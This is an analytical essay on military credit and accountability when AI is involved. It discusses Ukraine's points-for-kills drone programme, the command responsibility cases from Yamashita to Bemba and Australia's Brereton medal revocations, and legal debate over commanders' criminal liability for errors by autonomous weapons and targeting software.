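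*What Makes Creation Human?* links authorship of creative work to the ability to defend the work, respond to challenges and revise it. By that standard, the commander didn't author the tank plan, because the commander can't explain why it should work. But the commander can explain why it was reasonable to trust this system with these lives on that day. If the explanation is good, the commander deserves credit for that judgment.

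The commander may also deserve credit for moral courage, for backing a plan that the whole staff thinks absurd. But courage requires having something to lose. If the rules clear commanders of blame whenever they follow an authorised system, as Simpson recommends, following it takes much less courage. Simpson also thinks that once everyone knows the system plans better than people do, commanders will have a duty to comply, which makes following it routine.

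It is not obvious that the designers should be honoured instead. Danaher and Nyholm say that AlphaGo's programmers were not meaningfully responsible for its specific winning moves, because the program developed strategies that surprised them. The programmers deserve credit for building a system that could find such moves, but there may be nobody to honour for the moves themselves, or for the tank's route.

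### Ukraine's points for verified hits

Ukraine rewards drone units for results, regardless of how brave or skilful anyone was. Under its Army of Drones Bonus programme, better known as ePoints, units submit videos of their strikes. Analysts in Kyiv verify each hit, decide whether the target was damaged or destroyed, and award points to the unit responsible. Each claim needs at least two videos, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game*. In one case from April 2026, the first came from the attack drone and the second from a surveillance drone that filmed the body.

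The BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* listed the points Ukraine awarded in 2025, which included up to 50 for a rocket launcher, 40 for a destroyed tank, 20 for a damaged one, and six for killing a soldier, up from two. Capturing a soldier earned ten times as many points as killing one because Ukraine can exchange prisoners. That autumn, officials doubled the reward for killing a soldier to 12 points, and enemy drone pilots are now worth twice as much as infantrymen. The full current list is classified.

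Units spend the points on drones, ground robots and electronic warfare equipment at Brave1 Market, an online government shop, and the state pays the manufacturers. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported in April 2026 that nearly 95 percent of units operating drones had joined (*Over 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems, and other equipment were supplied*). Since January the programme had delivered more than 181,000 items, and units had placed orders worth 14 billion hryvnias. By July, more than 400 units had ordered over 500,000 items in all, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine turned combat into currency*.

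The points serve more as incentives than as honours. Russia had pulled its vehicles back from the front and was sending small groups of infantry instead, so Ukraine raised the value of killing an infantryman from two points to 12 to get its drone units to concentrate on them. The increase did not mean that killing one had become six times as brave or difficult. Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister behind the programme, told the BBC that "when we change the point values, we can see how motivation changes".

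The same results also bring honour. Top units appear on a public leaderboard. In January 2026, at a presentation of ePoints, President Zelensky gave Ukraine's highest decoration to two drone commanders, Oleh Huit and Yurii Fedorenko. The announcement (President of Ukraine, 2026) described their earlier service and gave their units' totals: about 12,000 targets in nine months for Huit's and more than 30,000 since June 2025 for Fedorenko's.

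Critics say the programme turns killing into a game. A soldier called Dymytro told the BBC that it came from a "twisted mental habit of turning everything into profit". He also complained that units wasted time claiming each other's hits and attacked already disabled vehicles to earn more points. Another soldier said points would not stop people deserting. Others were grateful for the equipment, and one said the rewards helped motivate worn-out men.

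The programme's incentives matter more than its distasteful resemblance to a game. The tenfold reward for prisoners gives units a reason to spare people who might surrender, but an operator who lets a lorry go because it might be carrying civilians earns nothing. The BBC and The Washington Post describe checks on whether a hit happened and who made it, but neither mentions a check on whether it was lawful. The programme has broadened since 2025, and units can now earn points for reconnaissance, logistics and evacuation.

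Automated guidance would make the points harder to interpret. A video of a burning tank doesn't show whether a pilot steered the drone through trees and jamming or merely selected the tank and let software do the rest. This matters a great deal if people read the leaderboard as a ranking of skill, but hardly at all if the aim is to send equipment to the units that will destroy most with it. A unit with better software could score more points, buy more drones and climb further without its pilots getting any better.

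Finding new ways to use the machines would still be a human achievement, and the ministry's *Updated e-Points system* describes a multiplier for innovative uses of unmanned systems. The ministry is also using its verified combat footage to help train AI models, so the pilots who earn points today may be helping to build systems that will need less of their skill.

### Medals for robots

If no person did enough to deserve the credit, perhaps the machine did. Soldiers have sometimes treated robots as though they could deserve it. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American bomb-disposal teams named their robots, and press reports described unofficial promotions, Purple Hearts and funerals for robots destroyed by bombs.

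Facing danger earns respect when someone has something to lose and goes anyway. A bomb-disposal robot goes up to the bomb while its operator stays behind cover, so it would have the better claim to honour if danger were all that mattered. But nobody has good reason to think that the robot fears the explosion or would mind it, and the operator steers it and makes the decisions. The robot meets at most two of Danaher and Nyholm's four conditions, since it helps to produce a valuable result but makes no sacrifice and chooses nothing.

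The Purple Heart was still a shrewd choice, because it requires only a wound and is probably the medal that a robot comes closest to earning. The robot falls short because only somebody who can suffer can be wounded. The team's ceremony makes sense as an expression of relief and gratitude, since the bomb might otherwise have killed one of them. They can be grateful that the robot was there without believing that it deserves anything.

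AlphaGo is a slightly harder case, because no operator chose Move 37. Lee reasonably admired the move, and officers at a headquarters might similarly admire a plan that their software produced. But a plan need only be excellent to be admired. To deserve a medal for it, the software would also need some commitment to the result, and as far as anyone can tell, it doesn't care whether it wins or loses. An official medal is also meant to encourage the recipient and others to do as well again. A medal for the software could encourage only the people around it, and the armed forces can reward them directly.

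## When is a commander answerable for what subordinates do?

Armed forces decorate commanders for what their troops achieve. Under command responsibility, courts can also convict commanders who failed to prevent or punish their troops' crimes, even if the commanders did not order, join in or want those crimes. The ICRC compares such a failure to killing someone by withholding food, another crime committed by failing to act. Lawyers agree on most of the doctrine and argue mainly about how much the commander must have known.

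### The trial of General Yamashita

Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded the Japanese army in the Philippines until he surrendered in September 1945. In the last months of the war, Japanese troops there murdered tens of thousands of civilians, many of them in Manila. The American army tried him before a commission of five generals for failing in his duty to control his troops and thereby permitting them to commit atrocities. The army did not charge him with ordering any. His lawyers argued that American attacks had wrecked his communications, and that naval troops he had told to leave Manila had committed the worst killings there. The commission found that the crimes were widespread and that he had not controlled his troops effectively, and it sentenced him to death.

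In the US Supreme Court case *In re Yamashita* (1946), Chief Justice Harlan Stone held for the majority that the charge against Yamashita, failing to control his troops, described a violation of the law of war. He reasoned that commanders had a duty to take the measures within their power to control their troops, because the rules protecting civilians would be largely useless if commanders could neglect that duty with impunity. The Court did not review the evidence, so it never decided whether Yamashita had neglected his duty.

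Two justices dissented. Frank Murphy objected to the charge itself, pointing out that "not even knowledge of these crimes was attributed to" Yamashita. He found no precedent for the charge in international law, and thought it perverse that the Americans had done all they could to destroy Yamashita's control of his army and then tried him for lacking it. Wiley Rutledge mainly attacked the fairness of the trial, in which the commission had admitted hearsay and given the defence little time to answer dozens of added allegations. The army hanged Yamashita 19 days after the ruling.

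It is still unclear what rule the Yamashita case established. Critics read it as strict liability, under which a commander is guilty if the troops commit enough crimes. Others think the commission inferred from the scale of the atrocities that Yamashita must have known about them. Later courts have avoided the strict liability reading. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg, trying senior German officers in the High Command case, refused to convict anyone merely for being in the chain of command. It required a personal failing so serious that it amounted to acquiescence in the crimes.

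### From Yamashita to the Rome Statute

Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions, was the first treaty to set out the doctrine in detail. Article 87 requires commanders to prevent breaches by the people under their control, suppress those that occur and report them to the authorities, as the ICRC's *Command responsibility and failure to act* explains. Commanders must also make sure their troops know the law. Under Article 86, superiors may face "penal or disciplinary responsibility" if they knew of a breach, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude that one was happening or about to happen, and did not take all feasible measures against it. The word "disciplinary" leaves states room to deal with some failures without a criminal trial.

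The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia drew a practical test from these articles in the Čelebići case, named after a prison camp in Bosnia where guards killed and tortured Bosnian Serb detainees in 1992. The trial judges ruled in 1998 and the appeal judges in 2001. The tribunal convicted Zdravko Mucić, who ran the camp, although his formal appointment was in doubt. It acquitted Zejnil Delalić, an influential local figure who helped organise the war effort, because he had no power over the guards.

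The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court (ICC), has its own rule on command responsibility in Article 28. The rule is stricter on military commanders than on civilian superiors, who are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

### The elements

Prosecutors must first prove that the accused was the superior of the people who committed the crime and had effective control over them, meaning a real ability to prevent or punish what they did. Rank is evidence of effective control, but a colonel may lose that control if troops stop obeying, and a militia leader may have it without any rank. Influence alone is not enough, as Delalić's acquittal shows.

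There must also be an underlying crime. If a patrol kills civilians through an honest mistake, it has usually committed no war crime, and its commander can't be liable for failing to prevent one. (This element causes much of the trouble when lawyers try to apply the doctrine to machines.)

The accused must have had the required knowledge, which is where the courts differ most.

Finally, the accused must have failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime or punish those who committed it. These are separate duties, so a commander who let a massacre go ahead can't make up for it by arresting the killers afterwards. Commanders who lack the power to punish may be able to meet their duty by reporting the crime to someone who has it. In 2003 the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges held, by three votes to two, that new commanders are not liable for failing to punish crimes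 their troops committed before the change of command. If the previous commander never found out and the new one does nothing, both may escape liability.

The Rome Statute arguably adds a requirement to prove causation, because it makes commanders liable for crimes committed "as a result of" their failure to exercise proper control. The Čelebići judges had required no such proof, since failing to punish a crime can't have caused it. In 2009 the ICC's pre-trial judges proposed a compromise, under which the failure to prevent a crime must have increased the risk that it would happen. This seems sensible, because a stricter test would acquit many careless commanders on the grounds that a determined subordinate might have killed even under a careful one, while having no test would let courts convict commanders for failings that made no difference.

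### One patrol and three standards of knowledge

Suppose a patrol captures four villagers and shoots them. The patrol's captain is at a base 20 kilometres away, has full control over the patrol and does nothing to stop the killings. The captain's knowledge could take several forms.

In one version, the sergeant says before setting out that the patrol will shoot any prisoners, and the captain doesn't object. In another, an interpreter has complained in writing that the patrol threatened to shoot its next prisoners, but the complaint lies unread on the captain's desk. In a third, the captain has received no warning because the unit has no complaints procedure and the captain never asks patrols what they did.

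| What the captain had | "Knew" | "Had reason to know" | "Should have known" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sergeant's announcement | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| An unread complaint | Not liable | Liable | Liable |
| No warning, through lack of supervision | Not liable | Not liable | Probably liable |

"Knew" means actual knowledge, though prosecutors may prove it with circumstantial evidence. If a captain's patrols had shot prisoners every week for a year, a court might not believe the captain's claim to have heard nothing.

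At the Yugoslavia tribunal, superiors could be liable for subordinates' crimes if they knew or "had reason to know" of them. The appeal judges in Čelebići held that superiors had reason to know if information available to them would have put them on notice. The information can be quite general, such as a report that some soldiers are violent or drink before missions, and the superior need not have read it. A complaint that a patrol had slapped a prisoner would be a weaker basis for holding its commander liable for murder, because it gives less warning of murder. The judges refused to hold superiors liable merely for failing to seek out information.

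For military commanders, the ICC's alternative to actual knowledge is "should have known." In 2009, the pre-trial judges read this as a negligence standard that requires commanders to take active steps to learn what their troops are doing. The captain who never asked would probably fail it. A captain who inspected patrols and questioned interpreters but was still deceived by a well-rehearsed lie would not be liable under any of the three standards.

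If the news reaches the captain the next morning, doing nothing about it from then on would be a failure to punish under every standard, whatever the captain knew the day before.

The best argument for "should have known" is that the narrower standards reward ignorance. Under them, a captain is safer without a complaints procedure, because it creates evidence that may later be used in court. The best argument against "should have known" is that it can label a negligent officer a murderer. German law addresses both problems well. Commanders who knowingly let a crime happen face the same punishment as the perpetrator, while those who fail in their duty to supervise commit a separate offence with a maximum of five years in prison, or three if the failure was only negligent. A captain who never asked what subordinates were doing could then be convicted of poor supervision rather than murder.

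### Bemba and the distant commander

Jean-Pierre Bemba led a Congolese rebel movement, the MLC, which sent troops into the neighbouring Central African Republic in October 2002 to support its president. Over about five months, the troops murdered, raped and pillaged. Bemba mostly stayed in Congo. In March 2016 the ICC convicted him as their commander, its first conviction under Article 28, and later sentenced him to 18 years. The trial judges found that he actually knew of the crimes, so the case did not test the "should have known" standard.

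The appeal judges acquitted Bemba by three votes to two. According to the ICC, the majority found that the trial judges had wrongly convicted him of specific acts outside the confirmed charges and had misjudged whether he took all necessary and reasonable measures. Bemba had set up an inquiry, put some soldiers on trial and written to the Central African authorities. The trial judges dismissed these efforts as inadequate and partly meant to protect his movement's reputation. In the ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* (2018), the majority held that commanders need not take every conceivable measure, and that the trial judges had paid too little attention to how hard it was for a "remote commander" to investigate troops in a foreign country. The majority did not settle whether Article 28 requires a causal link, and the judges disagreed about it in separate opinions.

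The dissenting judges thought the majority had second-guessed the trial judges' findings of fact. Amnesty International's *Making Sense of Command Responsibility* criticised the majority's explanations of what was wrong with the findings on Bemba's measures, but also faulted how the trial judges had applied Article 28.

The majority in Bemba's case was right that distance can limit what a commander can do, but it doesn't do so by itself. A court would have to ask what the distance prevented the commander from doing. Bemba had to rely on other people to investigate in a country whose government he didn't control, whereas a commander with live video of a strike and a recording to replay may be better informed than an officer in the next village.

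### What command responsibility is not

Ordering a crime is a different and usually more serious basis for liability. If the captain had told the patrol to shoot its prisoners, prosecutors would rely on the order, and it wouldn't matter whether the captain later tried to punish anyone. They would have to prove that the captain gave the order and intended the crime, or at least realised that it would probably follow. Prosecutors often fall back on command responsibility when they suspect an order but can't find evidence of one.

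At the other extreme, a commander can lose command without any proof of misconduct. Navies are known for holding captains to account for nearly anything that happens on their ships. The sleeping captain in Filler's example had no warning of the collision, and none of her subordinates had committed a war crime, so command responsibility could not apply to her.

### American military law

The United States hanged Yamashita but has never made command responsibility a separate offence in its Uniform Code of Military Justice. It has signed but not ratified Additional Protocol I, and it is not a party to the Rome Statute. Prosecutors can charge an American commander over subordinates' crimes in two main ways. They can treat the commander as a party to the crime, which generally requires showing that the commander ordered, encouraged or deliberately assisted it. They can also charge dereliction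 of duty, which is easier to prove but carries a much lighter sentence of at most two years, even when someone has died.

The best-known test was the trial of Captain Ernest Medina, whose company murdered several hundred Vietnamese villagers at My Lai in March 1968. The Army's field manual at the time held commanders responsible if they knew, or should have known from reports or other means, that their troops were committing war crimes. But the military judge told the jury that Medina was guilty only if he had actually known. Medina said he had not realised what was happening until it was too late, and the jury acquitted him in 1971. Under that judge's instruction, only the captain who heard the sergeant's announcement in the patrol example could be convicted.

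The Pentagon's Law of War Manual recognises command responsibility but takes its test from the High Command case, so the commander's neglect must amount to acquiescence in the crimes. Congress chose a broader rule for foreign detainees tried before military commissions. Under the Military Commissions Act of 2009, a superior is liable if he "knew, had reason to know, or should have known" of the crimes. The captain who never asked would thus face a greater risk of liability as a foreign detainee than as an American. It is hard to think of a good reason for this difference. American commanders are already subject to dereliction charges and administrative discipline, but those are different punishments for what may be the same failure.

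The Army punished Medina's divisional commander, Major General Samuel Koster, without trying him. After dropping the criminal charges over his handling of the massacre, it censured him, reduced him to brigadier general and withdrew his Distinguished Service Medal. Australia later took similar action against a group of officers.

### Australia withdraws its commanders' medals

In 2016 the Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force (IGADF) opened an inquiry into rumours of war crimes by special forces in Afghanistan. Paul Brereton, a judge and reserve major general, led the inquiry, and its report (IGADF, 2020) is usually called the Brereton Report. The inquiry found credible information about 23 incidents in which 25 special forces personnel allegedly killed 39 people unlawfully or mistreated two others (Australian Department of Defence, 2024). It was an administrative inquiry and convicted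 nobody. Witnesses had to answer its questions, but prosecutors generally couldn't use their answers against them, so a separate Office of the Special Investigator had to build any criminal cases.

Brereton found no credible information that troop, squadron or task group commanders knew of the crimes. According to SBS's *Australian commanders stripped of Afghan war honours after war crimes investigation*, he still held that they bore "moral command responsibility and accountability", and he recommended a review of their awards. Criminal charges against them would have been difficult because Australian law replaces the ICC's "should have known" standard with recklessness. Prosecutors must show that a commander was aware of a substantial risk of crimes and unjustifiably ignored it.

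Taking away a medal requires no such proof. The Australian Department of Defence says that only the Governor-General, who represents the monarch, can cancel a military honour. The department must first determine that the holder is no longer eligible for it or should no longer be entitled to it. The chief of the defence force can then ask the minister to recommend cancellation. According to the veterans' alliance ADSO, which quoted his letter, General Angus Campbell, then the chief, told at least seven officers that he was referring their awards to the minister. The minister would consider their replies and decide independently.

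On 12 September 2024 the defence minister, Richard Marles, announced his decision on the commanders' medals. He had warned 15 commanders that they might lose them, and fewer than 10 did, Region (2024) reported. The medals were for distinguished service, according to the BBC's *Australia strips officers' medals for war crimes culture*. Marles said privacy laws prevented him from giving the officers' names or the exact number. The officers could seek judicial review, but The New Daily (2024) described their options for appeal as limited.

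Marles justified withdrawing the medals on the ground that commanders accept responsibility for their units' failings. This comes close to strict liability, which would be indefensible as a basis for prison but is easier to defend as a basis for withdrawing this kind of medal. An officer who received it for commanding a task group well can hardly call its loss unjust if some of the group were murdering prisoners and the officer's supervision failed to reveal it, because the service was less distinguished than it had seemed. But losing a medal is also a public disgrace, and everyone involved understood it as blame, which is a good reason to give officers a proper chance to show that they supervised their troops well and were deceived. Some of the 15 kept their medals, which suggests that individual circumstances affected the decisions, although the secrecy makes it impossible to tell which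 ones did.

Most of the public objections concerned those who had not been punished. Campbell had commanded Australian forces in the Middle East from January 2011 to January 2012, when some of the alleged crimes took place, and he kept the Distinguished Service Cross he had received for it. AAP's *Military leaders stripped of medals over Afghan claims* reported that Senator Jacqui Lambie, a former soldier, asked how that was possible "when he was commanding them over there". In The Nightly's *Richard Marles hits back at Peter Dutton*, the opposition leader, Peter Dutton, complained that lower ranks were suffering while those higher up avoided scrutiny. Marles had followed Brereton, who thought that the higher headquarters were too far from the events and had encountered deceit when they tried to investigate.

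That distinction is reasonable if blame depends on control and knowledge, but it doesn't fit well with Marles's principle. If commanders answer for their units' failings whether or not they knew about them, Campbell's ignorance can't excuse him. If ignorance and distance can excuse a commander, each officer who lost a medal needed a finding that they had less of an excuse than Campbell. Such findings may exist, but the public has not seen them.

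Brereton had recommended revoking the task group's Meritorious Unit Citation, to show that the group as a whole was accountable. SBS reported that he wrote that what was now known "must disentitle the unit as a whole", while individual awards could not be revoked collectively. In April 2021 Dutton, then defence minister, decided to keep the citation. More than 3,400 people are eligible for it, most of whom had not been accused of anything. Individuals can still lose the right to wear it if a court convicts them of a serious offence or the department finds them implicated in serious wrongdoing. The 2024 decision took medals from some officers over crimes they had not known about, but it let Ben Roberts-Smith, a former special forces soldier, keep his Victoria Cross, the country's highest award. A judge in a civil case had found that he committed murder, which he denies.

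### The position in 2026

Two more reviews have appeared since. One examined complaints that Brereton's team had bullied witnesses. According to IGADF (2026), the reviewers listened to 92 recordings of interviews with 57 people and found no evidence of bullying, though they accepted that the process had distressed many witnesses.

The other review, IGADF's *Inquiry into the Cultural Context* (2026), examined the commanders. It describes an "inversion of authority" in the Special Air Service Regiment, the unit at the centre of the allegations, and oversight so degraded that misleading reports reached senior commanders for years. It also concludes that muddled command arrangements made accountability diffuse. The inquiry did not find that commanders at any level knew of war crimes or even reasonably suspected them. However, it could not interview Brereton's witnesses or anyone the special investigator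 might need, which weakens this as evidence of the commanders' innocence.

Some of the report's other findings reflect worse on the commanders. It found that the use of "throwdowns", weapons placed beside dead civilians to make them look like fighters, was widely known and left unaddressed, according to The Queenslander's *Consequences murky for out-of-control special forces* (2026). It also called the number of enemy dead "most unusual" given how few Australians were hurt, and suggested that commanders who missed this may have abandoned their curiosity. An international prosecutor might argue that the commanders should have known, but under Australian law a lack of curiosity is closer to a defence.

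The inquiry also wants medals for command to reflect the merits of what the recipient did. That would be a better safeguard than revoking them a decade later, but it depends on the people awarding the medals getting honest reports.

On 29 October 2026 the new chief of the defence force, Admiral Mark Hammond, told a Senate hearing that non-commissioned officers had been held to account. He acknowledged that none of their superiors had been prosecuted, and could not say in detail what consequences those superiors had faced. He also did not know whether the legal and intelligence officers who reportedly helped to hide misconduct had been penalised. Roberts-Smith and another former soldier, Oliver Schulz, now face war crimes charges, and both have pleaded not guilty.

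## Can a commander be criminally liable for what an AI system does?

A commander who uses an AI system to attack civilians on purpose, or who knows that it will hit them, can be guilty of a war crime, as with any other weapon. Liability is harder to establish when the system kills civilians nobody meant to kill. Prosecutors could try to convict the commander directly, for carrying out an unlawful attack, or through command responsibility, for failing to control whoever or whatever carried it out. Both approaches usually fail, and lawyers disagree about whether judges should adapt the law to make one of them work.

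### Intent, recklessness and machine error

The most relevant war crime is attacking civilians, which two treaties define differently. Additional Protocol I requires that the attacker acted "wilfully" and that civilians died or were injured. The Rome Statute requires that the attacker intentionally directed the attack against civilians, but not that anyone was harmed.

Criminal lawyers distinguish several states of mind, which the lorry strike can illustrate. An officer who approves the strike to kill a family on the lorry has direct intent. An officer who approves it only to clear the road, but is virtually certain that the people on the lorry are civilians, has indirect intent. One who sees a real risk that they are civilians, and takes it without good reason, is reckless. One who never thinks about the risk, but should have, is negligent.

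Both treaties cover both kinds of intent and neither covers negligence, but lawyers disagree about recklessness. According to Bo and colleagues, the ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I treats a reckless attack as wilful, and international tribunals have agreed, though some lawyers still don't. The Rome Statute's general rule requires "intent and knowledge", which includes awareness that a result "will occur in the ordinary course of events". ICC judges have taken this to mean virtual certainty, and many scholars conclude that recklessness isn't enough. Others think the statute might cover *dolus eventualis*, a concept from continental European law that resembles recklessness, in which a person foresees a likely result and accepts it. A commander who used an autonomous weapon knowing that it might well strike civilians could therefore be guilty under Additional Protocol I but not under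 the Rome Statute.

When a machine makes an error its user didn't want, the user often hasn't been even reckless. Suppose an autonomous weapon with a good test record mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier because of sunlight on its roof. The user didn't want this and had no particular reason to expect it. Bo and colleagues point out that nobody can intend or know what they can't foresee. They also cite the theory that complex, tightly linked systems will eventually have accidents, although designers often can't estimate how likely a given accident is. A user may therefore know that accidents happen without having foreseen this one. Automation bias also makes prosecution harder, because an officer who trusts the system too much may honestly fail to notice a risk.

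Bo and colleagues accept that commanders can't check everything and may generally assume that the engineers and legal reviewers did their jobs. But the weapon's manual will normally state where people may use it. If a commander uses a weapon in a town when its reviewers approved it only for the open sea, prosecutors can treat that as evidence of intent or knowledge. They might treat a failure to take precautions the same way. Some states go further than the treaties and punish certain war crimes committed through negligence.

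The law is less clear about a supervisor who watches the weapon turn towards the bus and doesn't press the button that would stop it. Lawyers disagree about whether failing to stop an attack counts as committing it, and the states that negotiated the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions. Command responsibility appeals to lawyers who worry about AI largely because it exists to deal with failures to act and because "should have known" is a lower standard than intent.

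### Is a machine a subordinate?

Command responsibility requires a superior with effective control over a subordinate. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, argue that software can be the subordinate. They write about cyber weapons that choose their own targets inside enemy networks, and their example is Stuxnet. This computer worm got into Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, probably on a USB stick, and found the controllers that ran the uranium centrifuges. It then made the centrifuges spin too fast until many broke. Natanz had no internet connection, so whoever sent the worm could not communicate with it once it was inside.

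Buchan and Tsagourias think soldiers are subordinates because they belong to an organised system in which commanders plan, give orders, supervise and correct. Software can belong to such a system too, since a commander can give it tasks, confine it to certain networks, and replace or withdraw it. Whether the commander's control is effective depends on the design. A commander who receives live reports and can change the software's instructions or shut it down has effective control, but one whose weapon works too fast to follow, or sits in a sealed network like the one at Natanz, may not. Buchan and Tsagourias acknowledge that this makes the doctrine weakest for the most autonomous weapons.

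Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, replies that commanders can also replace, withdraw or confine ordinary weapons such as missiles, which nobody considers subordinates. The ICC's trial judges in Bemba's case listed signs of effective control, many of which make sense only between people, such as the power to promote or discipline someone. Commanders train soldiers on the assumption that they have common sense and a basic morality, and can threaten them with punishment if training fails, but neither approach works on a weapon.

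Spadaro also argues from the definition of effective control, the ability to prevent or punish crimes. No commander can punish a machine or hand it over to prosecutors, so a commander of machines could never perform some of the duties that the doctrine imposes. Buchan and Tsagourias respond that the Rome Statute requires commanders to "repress" crimes, which the ICC's trial judges defined broadly enough to include restraining or holding back. Correcting faulty software could therefore count as repressing crimes.

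Spadaro's argument is more convincing. The doctrine is needed because soldiers can choose to commit crimes their commander never wanted, whereas a weapon makes no such choice and a commander who misuses one can be held directly liable. The doctrine still applies to the people who use AI systems. If an operator deliberately uses an autonomous weapon to attack a village, a superior who knew and did nothing can be liable, just as if the operator had used a rifle.

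### Can a machine commit the underlying crime?

Even if a machine could be a subordinate, its commander would be liable only if the machine committed a crime. Buchan and Tsagourias offer two arguments that it can. The bolder is that software can have the required state of mind, because it can register that a target will be destroyed and its programmers can set the confidence level required for a strike. They prefer a simpler argument, that the forbidden act is enough without the state of mind. A court can convict a commander without identifying the soldiers who committed the crime, and it can hardly establish the state of mind of soldiers it hasn't identified. Commanders must also intervene before a crime is complete. And if a mentally ill soldier kills civilians, the commander can be liable for failing to prevent it even though the soldier is not liable.

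Spadaro answers that an excuse such as mental illness is an exception for someone who would normally be answerable, whereas a machine can never have a guilty mind. She holds that the subordinate must have fulfilled every element of the crime, including the mental one.

A more serious problem is that Buchan and Tsagourias's view would treat machine errors more harshly than human ones. In the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, Chris Jenks, an American law professor, describes two cases in which the crew of one weapon and the software of another each mistake a school for an enemy command post and attack it. The crew's honest mistake is not a war crime, so their commander isn't liable. If the forbidden act alone is enough when software commits it, the second weapon's commander could be liable for the same mistake. Buchan and Tsagourias would still require that commander to have been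 at fault, but the crew's commander would escape liability even if equally at fault.

Spadaro's view has its own awkward consequence, which is that it protects commanders whenever the human operator of an AI system couldn't foresee what it would do, because then the operator committed no crime either. The more an army leaves to software, the fewer of its operators will have guilty minds, and the fewer of its commanders can be liable for them. A careless commander might face less risk of liability with an unpredictable weapon than with brutal soldiers. Spadaro accepts that the doctrine can't fill this gap and warns that stretching it would make anyone nominally in charge liable for negligence. She proposes keeping a human in sufficient control of the weapon to be directly responsible. That is good advice for people who write rules about weapons, but it doesn't give prosecutors a way to hold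 commanders liable when an army has ignored it.

### What must the commander foresee?

Lawyers also disagree about what commanders could be expected to know. Jenks and Roff argue in *AI Enabled Weapons* that commanders cannot meet the "should have known" standard once AI systems carry out much of the work. An AI system may give a commander no recognisable sign of a coming violation.

Jenks gives some reasons for this in his Lieber Institute post. A weapon might keep learning new targets from radar images after its legal review, and an enemy could trick it into learning the wrong ones. Armed forces may want some unpredictability, because it makes a weapon harder to counter. Other people will also have decided how much risk to accept before the weapon reaches the commander.

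Jenks and Roff would judge commanders by a standard of reasonableness. Armed forces would have to train them in the circumstances, environments and levels of risk for which each system is suitable. This training would have to be common enough for other officers to judge whether a colleague had acted reasonably. They also propose "acquisition accountability". Under this proposal, if a violation was objectively foreseeable when officials approved the weapon, those officials, rather than the commander, should be criminally liable. Jenks accepts that nobody would be criminally liable for the weapon's first error if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, and he points out that the law already treats human errors this way.

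Buchan and Tsagourias think the "should have known" standard is demanding but possible to meet. Commanders can't excuse themselves by saying they don't understand the technology. They should know if the weapon confused civilian and military networks in an exercise, if a security company has reported a defect, or if an available update would make the weapon more accurate. They must also scrutinise the information the system provides. But they need only know what a reasonable commander would have known in their position. A commander who weighs the information sensibly and still reaches the wrong conclusion is not liable.

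On this reading, "should have known" already includes a reasonableness test, so Jenks and Roff seem to overstate the difficulty. Buchan and Tsagourias also note that a reasonable commander wouldn't deploy a weapon whose behaviour nobody could control or reliably predict. A weapon's unpredictability might therefore be evidence of the commander's negligence rather than an excuse for it.

Jenks and Roff are more convincing about training. Experienced officers can judge whether a captain should have noticed that a patrol was becoming violent, but far fewer could judge whether the captain should have noticed that a program was getting worse at recognising lorries. Until more officers can, judges will have little basis for deciding what a reasonable commander would have known.

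Prosecuting officials for their part in acquiring a weapon would probably require a new criminal offence. Buchan and Tsagourias exclude people who develop or authorise weapons from command responsibility because they have no effective control over how the weapons are used. Prosecutors could instead charge an official with aiding a war crime, but the Rome Statute would require them to prove that the official acted "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, so the charge would not cover an official who approved a bad weapon through carelessness.

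### Preventing and punishing

Prevention is the easiest part of the doctrine to apply to machines. Buchan and Tsagourias would require commanders to make sure someone has tested the weapon, limit where and when it operates, supervise it where possible and be ready to switch it off. Spadaro thinks commanders must take similar measures as part of supervising the human operators, who need to know how the weapon can malfunction and how to deactivate it.

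Buchan and Tsagourias also conclude that if a cyber weapon in a sealed enemy network is about to attack a civilian target and its commander can no longer reach it, the commander may have to warn the enemy that it is there. This follows from the duty to take all necessary and reasonable measures, but few commanders seem likely to do it.

Buchan and Tsagourias would replace the commander's duty to punish with a duty to have the defect corrected or withdraw the weapon until it is safe. They would impose the same duty on a new commander who inherits the weapon. Courts don't require new commanders to punish crimes that soldiers committed before they took command, but the case for a duty is stronger with software because a fault that caused one unlawful strike may well cause another, whoever is in command.

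Both sides agree that a system's first error changes the commander's legal position. Spadaro says that a weapon's first malfunction may involve no crime, but it puts the operator and the commander on notice. If the operator keeps using the faulty weapon with the state of mind that a war crime requires, a commander who allows it can be liable. The commander may have to take the weapon out of service until it is fixed. Jenks likewise says that if a commander knows a system has attacked a school by mistake and sends it on more missions, the commander could foresee its later strikes on the wrong buildings.

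### Digital subordinates and digital co-perpetrators

In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) want judges to adapt existing law to decision-support systems. Their main examples come from Israel's war in Gaza. One is Lavender, a program that scored Palestinians by their similarity to known members of armed groups. According to press reports they cite, it initially flagged as many as 37,000 men and was wrong up to 10 percent of the time. Analysts often spent only 20 seconds on each name, mainly checking that the person was male.

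Scharf and Bazzy would treat such programs as "digital subordinates". Commanders would have to make sure that the programs were properly designed, tested and monitored, and could be liable for what they should have known. Any punishment would fall on the people responsible for the program, including developers, procurement officers and operators, whom Scharf and Bazzy also regard as commanders because each controls part of the system.

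Their second proposal is to treat the programs as "digital co-perpetrators" and the people who knowingly rely on them as accessories. The precedent is the ICC's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, over an attack on the village of Bogoro. Katanga had supplied the attackers with weapons and other support, knowing that they were likely to commit crimes. Scharf and Bazzy think an officer who deploys a program with known risks of unlawful harm could be similarly liable.

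Scharf and Bazzy reject strict liability. The Rome Statute requires fault, so states would have to amend it to allow strict liability, and Scharf and Bazzy doubt that many governments would accept new limits on their forces. They also report fears that negotiating new rules could weaken the Geneva Conventions. Their own proposals would not require a new treaty, because judges could adopt them.

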